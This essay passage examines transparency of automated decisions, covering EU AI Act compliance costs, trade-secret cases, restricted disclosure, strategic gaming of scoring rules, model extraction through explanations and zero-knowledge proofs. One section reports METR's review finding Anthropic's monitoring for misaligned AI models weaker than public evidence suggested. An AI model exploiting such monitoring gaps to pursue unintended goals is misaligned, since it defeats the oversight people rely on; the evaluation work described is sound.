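The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had published New and Castro's case against transparency requirements, used the study in 2021 to predict that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years. It also warned that a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros could pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk system. Members of the study team objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already. The 400,000 euros are mainly for a quality management system, which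 the study estimated would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,000 a year to maintain. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) gave lower figures: 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a system worth 170,000, plus 3,000 to 7,500 to verify compliance. It allowed for work that firms do anyway and counted the cost of human oversight separately. As might be expected, the Commission, which wanted the law, came out near the bottom of the range, and the think tank, which opposed it, came out near the top. All these figures are forecasts, and nobody can yet compare them with what firms actually spend, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

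### The burden on small firms

The claim that small firms suffer most is based on largely fixed costs. A technical file takes about as long to write whether the model scores 500 applications or 50,000. If documents and information cost 8,000 euros, that is 16 euros per application in the first case and 16 cents in the second. Maintaining a quality management system would add about 143 euros per application in the first case and 1.43 euros in the second.

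This probably places a disproportionate burden on small developers, but there is little direct evidence of its size. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), an industry association report, draws on interviews with nine start-ups and small firms, all nominees for the association's own award. The interviews are evidence of founders' concerns, but the sample is too small and selective to establish what compliance costs small firms in general. The argument is also weaker for a small bank that buys its model, because the developer writes one technical file and spreads the cost over all its customers.

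The AI Act already made concessions to small and medium-sized firms, including a simplified form for technical documentation and lower limits on fines. In the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, the Commission wanted to extend these to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. It expected simpler documentation and the related changes to save at least 225 million euros a year, which is another forecast, made by the institution that proposed the change. The postponement helps firms of every size, so it doesn't specifically address the disadvantage of being small.

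A shorter technical file seems a reasonable answer to that disadvantage, if it still includes the test results. There is less reason to excuse small lenders from explaining refusals to applicants, because the cost of doing so rises with the number of refusals and is therefore more proportionate to a lender's size.

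## The objection from trade secrets

A developer that can afford the paperwork may still not want to publish its scoring rule, because competitors could copy it. Suppose the developer spent 170,000 euros on the loan model and licenses it to ten banks for 25,000 euros each, for a profit of 80,000. If the formula becomes public, a competitor that never paid for the past loans or the tests can offer it for 5,000. If the developer matched that price, it would take in 50,000 euros and lose 120,000. According to the objection, developers who expect this will spend less on new models, which also hurts applicants whom a better model would have approved.

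The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2022), which represents technology companies, wants lawmakers to ensure that transparency rules don't force companies to "divulge sensitive IP [intellectual property] or source code". It adds that source code wouldn't show how a system made a decision. The two points are compatible because a competitor can run a program without understanding it, which wouldn't help an applicant who needs to understand it. ITI does support giving people clear information about decisions that harm their fundamental rights, and a way to challenge them. The OECD likewise asks for explanations but generally exempts source code and proprietary datasets.

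EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret can last forever, whereas a patent expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, notes that AI systems don't fit easily into patent or copyright law, so companies rely mostly on secrecy.

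How much a competitor gains depends on what the bank discloses:

| The bank discloses | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|
| That a model took part | Nothing |
| How the model came about | Data sources and methods to imitate, if the record is detailed |
| The scoring rule | The finished product |
| Error rates | Nothing to copy, only a standard to beat |
| The reasons in one case | Very little, though many letters together may reveal a simple rule |

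The objection therefore applies to the rule and the more detailed parts of the development record, but it gives a bank no reason to hide its error rates.

A simple rule is also hard to keep secret. A tester can recover the loan formula with four invented applicants, and four real applicants with sufficiently different finances could do the same by comparing letters that state their scores and the facts behind them. Discovering a secret by testing a product is generally legal in both the EU and the United States, so a developer that relies on keeping such a formula secret has weak protection even without a duty to publish.

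SCHUFA's history suggests that the scoring rule may not be a credit agency's most valuable asset. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep the weights in its score confidential as a business secret, but in 2026 SCHUFA itself published the points for its new score. A competitor can now copy the table, but without SCHUFA's files on 68 million people it can't score many of them. A small developer whose only asset is its formula has more to lose from disclosure.

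### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading European ruling on trade secrets and automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman identified as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak.

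CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It lost in October 2019. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she couldn't understand from this how the score was produced. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, declined to do so. It considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since losing.

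CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company owed her. The expert said the company had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also said the company should provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received made her credit standing look very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

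On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the calculation is complex. If the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

The Court didn't adopt the expert's list, however. Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company might instead tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. The conflict with trade secrecy is therefore smaller than both sides had assumed, since the GDPR often doesn't require the company to send the information a competitor wants most.

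The conflict remains when the rule is as simple as the loan formula. The bank could tell the applicant that the score would have been 43 with one missed payment and 53 with none. That explanation is good by the Court's standard, but it also reveals that a missed payment takes off 10 points. A bank with a neural network could give the same kind of explanation and reveal much less, because the effect of a missed payment differs from one applicant to the next. This gives banks an unfortunate incentive to use less readable models.

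If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Lawmakers can't decide the outcome in advance, so the Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret. The authority or court may let the company withhold some information, but shouldn't let it withhold everything.

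This makes it harder to hide behind an unjustified claim of secrecy, because a bank now has to show the supposed secret to an official, who may find that it is a formula with three inputs or that the explanation in the bank's letter is false. But the procedure is slow. CK won her case in October 2019, and more than five years later the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling. Few people would pursue a company that long over a phone contract, and someone who needs a mortgage can't wait for the result.

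### Two American cases with opposite results

In the United States, people have mostly challenged secret algorithms under the constitutional right to due process, which binds public bodies but not private banks. *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Eric Loomis was charged over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he noted that COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk.

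Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the score because the company that made COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, since it came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain a score to warn, among other things, that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors.

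A judge who reads the warning still doesn't know how far to discount the score. Checking the inputs is also less useful than the court assumed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was denied parole after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but without the weights he couldn't show how much it had affected his score. The loan applicant would be in the same position if they could prove that one missed payment was an error but didn't know whether it had lowered their score by 1 point or 10.

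Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it used these scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert got far more access than any individual teacher could have had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. They were also difficult to correct, because each teacher's score depended on everyone else's and changing one could mean rerunning the whole analysis.

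In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial without ordering SAS to publish anything. The judge reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't effectively challenge, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm for those decisions and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

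This is an attractive answer to the objection because the developer keeps its secret. SAS lost only one use of its product. If enough customers had to give up such uses, developers would have a commercial reason to make their systems easier to check. The Wisconsin court instead allowed the score to be used without disclosure of the secret, which put the defendant at a disadvantage.

### xAI and California's training data law

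Neither of those cases decided whether a government can make a developer publish information about how it built a model. That question is now before a federal appeals court. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or protected works.

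xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily on finding sources that their competitors aren't using. The law, they write, "hands competitors a roadmap". They say it violates the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, under which the government must pay for private property it takes, as well as the right to free speech, because the state would compel xAI to publish information. They also call the law too vague.

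According to the same motion, consumers care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its datasets. This is in effect an argument for transparency of outcomes rather than processes. But people can't always interpret test results without knowing whether the training data contained the answers. CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, gives another reason for disclosure in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it without information about the data.

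CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it got from other people. This is less convincing, because a selection can be secret even if every item in it is public. A competitor who knew which thousand websites had proved most useful would save a lot of work. The people who wrote those websites have their own reason to want the list, but a claim about their rights doesn't show that the list is worthless to competitors.

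Older American cases offer some support to both sides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. But it found no taking where Monsanto had given the government data on its pesticides knowing that officials might disclose it. By that reasoning, a developer that collects data today has fair warning. But AB 2013 also covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, and xAI's complaint is stronger for those systems. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A list of ingredients is somewhat like a list of datasets.

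In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026* that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general and abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge on the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret precisely in a public filing would give it away. But courts can accept such descriptions under seal, so a company that never gets specific invites the suspicion that it has little to protect.

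xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish remains in force, and the proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but its effects may be wider. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling on free speech could undermine disclosure laws throughout the country, even if the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, doesn't win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test when a law makes companies publish accurate information about their products.

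Meanwhile, companies have been publishing summaries of their training data, and these reveal little that a competitor could copy. OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's summary is similarly broad. S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group on California's side, says xAI has complied without apparent harm to its business. That seems plausible, but it is evidence only about vague summaries. These summaries also don't let an illustrator find out whether a model was trained on one of their drawings. If California demands more detail, the summaries will be more useful to the illustrator, but xAI's argument will also be stronger.

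### Showing the secret to a regulator

The main reply to the trade secret objection is restricted disclosure, in which the developer shows the information only to a court, regulator or assessor bound to confidentiality. A financial supervisor who reads the loan formula won't sell it to other banks, so the developer keeps its customers and its reason to invest. Some risk remains, because officials can leak information or take jobs with competitors. Söderlund calls this arrangement "qualified transparency", after an idea of the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, and argues that the EU AI Act puts it into practice.

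The EU's directive on trade secrets already allows other laws to require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, but lets regulators and courts obtain the code for a specific investigation if they protect it. The industry's appeal to digital trade rules is therefore weaker when regulators or courts want to inspect a system than when a law would require publication.

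Once the AI Act's postponed rules apply, information about a high-risk credit model will reach different people:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The supervising authority, for a bank usually the financial supervisor | The technical file and the data used for training and testing |
| The same authority, on a reasoned request | The source code, if it is necessary for checking compliance and the file and tests aren't enough |
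| Authorities that protect fundamental rights | The documentation, where they need it for their work |
| The bank, if it bought the model | The instructions for use, including accuracy and known limitations |
| The public | A short entry in the EU database |
| The applicant | An explanation of the decision, under the AI Act or the credit and data protection rules |

The authorities must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential and may ask only for what they strictly need. If the supervisor finds that the model discriminates, it does not have to publish the formula to order the developer to correct the model or take it off the market.

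Restricted disclosure only partly helps the refused applicant. A supervisor with the formula and the file can catch an error, such as two wrongly recorded missed payments, without the applicant seeing the formula. But the applicant may want to argue that 10 points is too much for a missed payment, perhaps because the payment was three days late during a stay in hospital. Only someone who knows the number can make that argument, so under restricted disclosure the bank and the supervisor discuss whether the rule is reasonable without the person it affects.

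The applicant also can't force the supervisor to investigate. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to the authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The GDPR is stronger because it requires a data protection authority to handle a complaint and tell the person the outcome. Confidentiality also makes it hard for the public to judge the regulator's work, as the critics of explanation point out.

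Söderlund sees other limits. The Act relies mainly on developers to assess their own high-risk systems, so in most cases no outsider checks a model before it goes on the market. National authorities also have a great deal to supervise. Even full access doesn't make a neural network easy to understand, and the Houston expert had a milder version of this problem.

An applicant could get more without the bank publishing anything. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the EU directive lets a court restrict who sees the documents, but the court must admit at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court or authority could treat a disputed loan the same way and show the formula to an expert who acts for the applicant and is bound by a duty of confidentiality. The expert could then argue about the 10 points. This would be too expensive for most refused loans, though a consumer organisation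 could do it once on behalf of thousands of applicants. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a bank applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule, but they can't show that the rule is good.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Two AI developers began a voluntary form of restricted disclosure in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within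 an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners have a legal right to see the books, and the bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas the AI assessors have access because the companies agreed to it. But bank examiners normally keep what they learn about a particular bank confidential, while METR can publish its conclusions. For people outside the company, that right to publish may be worth more than a regulator's stronger powers, as long as the redactions stay narrow.

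A review that METR published on 20 October gives some idea of what outsiders miss. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

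Confidential examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public evidence would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Restricted disclosure worked here to the extent that METR's conclusion became public even though the examples did not.

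The same episode shows how much the terms matter. Readers have to rely on METR's description of the examples, so they can't judge whether METR was too harsh or too lenient, and another expert can't repeat the assessment. If Anthropic had been able to remove the conclusion too, the public would have had only the more flattering picture. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it, not just embarrass the company.

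A rule on redactions could reduce this problem. For example, the duty in California's SB 53 to describe and justify redactions could be extended to assessors' reports. An assessor should also be free to say whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse, as METR did. Delays need a limit too, because a report published after the company has replaced the model comes too late for the people who were using it.

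## The objection from gaming and attack

A bank may want to hide its scoring rule from applicants as well as competitors. Applicants who know which factors count can game the rule by changing what the bank sees without becoming more likely to repay. The bank then lends to people who default, or tightens its rule for everyone. Public authorities often give this reason for keeping parts of their fraud detection secret, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, part of a training course on AI and data protection.

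### Hiding debt from a published rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the worry into a game. Their first example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The game has three steps:

1. A rule-maker publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people.
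2. Each person sees the rule and may change their facts from x to y, at a cost c(x, y).
3. The rule-maker applies the rule to the changed facts, and succeeds if the decision is right for the original ones.

Each person picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). The model counts acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected person therefore changes their facts only if they can get accepted with c(x, y) below 2. The rule-maker can work this out before publishing the rule.

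Suppose a second applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 45. The loan is worth 1,000 euros to this applicant, and hiding debt, perhaps by moving it to a relative's name, costs 100 euros per thousand. Each thousand hidden adds one point, so hiding 5 thousand brings the score to 50 and secures the loan. This costs 500 euros and leaves the applicant 500 euros better off. Hiding debt pays until the cost reaches 1,000 euros, at 10 thousand hidden, so anyone with a true score above 40 and enough debt to hide can now get a loan.

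If the bank raises the cutoff to 60, the second applicant would have to hide 15 thousand for 1,500 euros and gives up. Somebody with a true score of 55 can still get the loan by hiding 5 thousand. If everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 did this, the bank would approve almost exactly the people it wanted in the first place. But some people won't lie, and some have no debt to hide:

| Applicant | Secret rule, cutoff 50 | Published rule, cutoff 50 | Published rule, cutoff 60 |
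|---|---|---|---|
| True score 45, hides debt if it pays | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| True score 55, hides debt if it pays | Approved | Approved | Approved, after spending 500 euros |
| True score 55, honest | Approved | Approved | Refused |

An average applicant who tells the truth scores 55, so the bank would refuse them under the new cutoff. It would also refuse someone with an income of 10, no debt and no missed payments, who scores 55 and couldn't cheat in this way.

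Raising the cutoff is a crude response, and Hardt and colleagues looked for better ones. They found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends on separate values for the starting point and the end point, as it does with books or hidden debt. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for large problems. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

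Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, though they allow that a good rule may sometimes need secrecy. People also try to game rules they don't know. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of people who open or close credit cards in the hope of a better score. Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues described in 2021 how Uber drivers shared information in online communities and found ways to game the company's system, which Uber then kept changing. An unpublished rule is therefore often partly known, which favours applicants who have well-informed friends or can pay an adviser.

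### Which facts people can fake

The loan example works because the second applicant can hide debt cheaply. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a decision in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The fact that the system measures is a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
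2. People can change that fact.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

Missed payments fail the second condition because they are in the past and other lenders have recorded them. Income mostly fails the third or the fourth. An applicant could forge payslips, which is risky if the bank checks them, or find a better-paid job, which does make repayment more likely. Debt meets all four conditions if the bank relies on what the applicant writes on the form, but meets them much less well if the bank checks with a credit agency. The bank could therefore publish the 10 points for a missed payment at little risk, and it should probably check debts whether or not it publishes anything.

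The development process is even harder to game. Applicants can't change which past loans the developer used, what objective it set for the model, or how the model performed in tests. The risk of gaming therefore doesn't justify a bank's withholding its error rates. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that, before writing the article, she had suspected that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy or how far an algorithm really can't be explained.

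The bank should welcome some changes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, study people who can put their effort into different activities when the evaluator sees only the results. For example, a student may raise a grade by studying or by copying someone's homework. A rule can get people to do the useful thing only if they can't produce the same results with less effort.

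In the loan example, paying off a thousand of debt and hiding it both add one point. If hiding the debt is easier, the applicant will hide it no matter how heavily the bank penalizes debt, because a bigger penalty increases the reward for both equally. The bank has to make hiding harder or rely on other facts. Publishing the rule then helps, because people can't pay off debt to improve their score unless they know that debt counts. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the rule or how one factor affects another, which probably describes most loan applicants.

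Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) modelled an employer that chooses between a secret and a published hiring algorithm, and found that publishing leaves the employer better off under a broad set of conditions. In some cases the algorithm also predicts better. Suppose it looks at a skill that matters for the job and at a certificate that good candidates merely happen to have. Once the algorithm is published, every candidate gets the certificate, so it no longer distinguishes them. The employer then has to rely on the skill, and candidates have a reason to learn it.

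The candidates aren't always better off, since they have to make the extra effort and the certificate may now gain them nothing. The results also come from a mathematical model. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, points out that the model leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition. But the results do refute the assumption that gaming must make a published algorithm worse than a secret one.

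### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

The best measurement of the harm from disclosure comes from an experiment in Nairobi. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a smartphone app that imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which score people by how they use their phones. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid small rewards to 1,557 participants.

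At first the app only recorded how people normally used their phones. It then paid them to change one habit at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, so that the researchers could learn how hard each habit was to change. In the last stage, it offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them, based on their phone use, as having a high income or some other characteristic such as intelligence. Some people, chosen at random, saw only the offer, while others also saw the rule for calculating the payment. In one example from the 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. People who saw a rule also got a calculator with sliders to try out different habits.

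Some habits were far easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the working day. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits about twice as easily as those at the 10th, so a published rule that people can game tends to reward those who are good at gaming.

The researchers compared two kinds of rule. The standard kind assumes that people will go on behaving as they did before. The "strategy-robust" kind expects them to respond, and minimises the average of:

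(y − α − β × (x + β / c))²

Here y is the right payment, x is the person's normal behaviour, β is the weight the rule gives that behaviour, α is a constant and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The term β / c is the expected gaming, which is large when the weight is high or the behaviour is easy to change.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the weights for predicting income. The standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The values of c were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so a typical person who knew the rule should make about one more call a week and send about 11 fewer texts. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls only a little, to 0.542, but cut the weight on texts sent to 0.107.

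Disclosure made the standard rule perform 23 percent worse and the robust rule 9.3 percent worse. Both figures are rough. The loss for the robust rule could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent, and a 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reports losses of 17 percent for the standard rule and 6 percent for the robust one. In the 2020 version, the typical error across all the characteristics was $4.00 for the standard rule when it was secret and $4.93 when it was disclosed. The disclosed robust rule had a typical error of $4.31, so using it avoided most of the error that disclosure added.

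Participants who didn't know the rule were bad at guessing it. When the app asked them to behave like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though this may have been due to chance. Secrecy offered some protection in this case, at least for the few weeks the test lasted.

The 23 percent is not a good estimate of the harm transparency would do in lending, because phone habits are close to a worst case. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anybody richer, so any change in them is pure gaming. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income. The facts a bank usually relies on are harder to fake and more closely related to repayment.

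People may, however, go to more trouble for a mortgage than for $10. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. That is a serious cost, so a government that plans to publish such a rule should first check which of the rule's inputs people can change.

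### SyRI and the secrecy of fraud detection

The gaming objection carries more weight in fraud detection than in lending, because people who commit fraud have a strong reason to mislead the system. The Dutch government relied on this objection to defend SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which analysed a wide range of personal data to predict who might be committing benefits or tax fraud. When campaign groups took the State to court, it refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour.

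In February 2020 the Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the law gave welfare recipients too little information about the model's indicators and how it worked. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, notes that the judgment is final because the State didn't appeal.

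The court did not order the State to publish the risk models, however, so the judgment is a limited precedent for requiring publication. Anyone who wants to see a particular model has to apply through administrative channels. The court objected to a system that intruded on people's private lives and that neither they nor the judges could check. The State had described SyRI as fairly simple, but the court couldn't verify this without the model.

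A fraud agency can often separate the information that helps fraudsters from the rest. Suppose a model flags benefit claimants whose homes use hardly any water, because they may be living somewhere else. A claimant who knows the threshold can leave a tap running, so the agency has a good reason to keep it secret. The agency has less reason to hide that it compares benefit claims with wages reported by employers, since a claimant can't change what the employer reports. It could also publish how often the model flags innocent people, and show the thresholds to an independent reviewer who must keep them confidential.

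### What explanations give away

Even a bank that never publishes its model may reveal it through explanations. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations based on gradients, which show how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For the loan formula, the gradient is 0.5 for income, −1 for debt and −10 for missed payments. These are the formula's weights, so an applicant could work out the whole rule from one such explanation and their score.

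Neural networks take more work to copy. For a simple type of network with d inputs and h units in its hidden layer, Milli and colleagues proved that someone can recover the model from a number of gradients that grows roughly as h × log h. Someone who sees only the model's decisions needs a number of decisions that grows at least as fast as d × h. Explanations therefore give a copier the biggest advantage when a model has many inputs.

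Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. For two larger image models, explanations reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

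A copy of the model is useful to competitors, and it also makes gaming easier, because its owner can test changes without sending the bank a suspicious number of applications. But these experiments concern people who can query a model as often as they like and get a full gradient each time. A company that offers explanations through an open online service should worry about copying, and can limit how many explanations it gives and how detailed they are. The risk is a poor excuse for refusing to explain decisions to rejected applicants, who each get one letter with two or three reasons.

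Explanations can also reveal whose data trained the model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether an outsider could use explanations to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Gradient-based explanations leaked significant information about this, because a model tends to behave differently around the cases it learned from. Methods that vary the inputs and observe the output leaked less.

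For a bank, the leak might reveal only that someone once had a loan there. It would be more serious if a developer had trained the model entirely on people in debt counselling, because the leak would then reveal that someone had been in counselling. This is a reason to choose the kind of explanation carefully. Telling an applicant "you missed two payments" does not reveal anything about other people, and neither does a counterfactual based on the applicant's own figures.

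A counterfactual has a different weakness, which is that it can help applicants cheat. If the bank sends the second applicant a letter saying that 5 thousand less debt would have been enough, the applicant also learns exactly how much debt to hide. But the same letter helps an honest applicant who plans to pay off the 5 thousand, so the bank should check the debt and still send the letter.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

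In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical way to hold an organisation to a rule that it keeps secret. For the bank it would work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank puts its rule and a long random number into a mathematical function, which returns a short string of characters. It publishes the string, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank can't find a different rule that would produce the same one.
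2. For each application, the bank computes the decision and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to these facts, gives this result.
3. The applicant checks the proof with software that doesn't come from the bank. The first applicant would see an income of 30, a debt of 12, two missed payments and a refusal.
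4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the bank to show it the rule and the random number. The court puts them into the same function and sees whether the published string comes out.

The random number prevents applicants from guessing the loan formula. The formula contains only a few round numbers, so without the random number an applicant could try likely formulas until one produced the published string. If the decision involves chance, as in a visa lottery, the organisation also has to commit to its source of random numbers. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until the person it preferred won.

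The scheme prevents some abuses. The bank can't use a harsher rule for one customer, or change the rule after a complaint and claim it was always that way. Applicants learn which facts the bank used, so someone whose record wrongly shows two missed payments would notice the error. The proof doesn't reveal how to game the rule, although people can still learn something about the rule by comparing results.

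A proof that a bank followed its secret rule doesn't show that the rule is fair. If the rule marked down Friday applications, the bank could still produce a valid proof for each one. The proof also doesn't show that the facts used were true or that the loan officer followed the score, and it doesn't give the applicant a reason for the refusal. The bank can prove some statements about the rule itself, such as that ethnicity isn't one of the inputs, or that approval rates for two groups in a given set of cases differ by less than a certain amount. Somebody still has to decide which statements matter and whether those cases are representative.

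How long a proof takes depends on the model. A formula with three inputs takes a few arithmetic steps and a comparison, which a computer can prove almost instantly. Language models take much longer because each answer involves billions of steps. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025 a system called zkPyTorch took 2.2 seconds for a fairly small image classifier and about 150 seconds for each token, or piece of a word, from a version of the language model Llama 3. At that speed, a refusal letter of 200 tokens would take more than eight hours to prove, although the model could write it in seconds.

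Faster hardware and better methods will probably reduce these times, but a bank wouldn't need to prove every decision. It could commit to its model and all its results, and a regulator could then pick a few hundred applications at random and ask for proofs of those. The bank wouldn't know which ones the regulator would pick, so it would risk being caught each time it departed from the rule.

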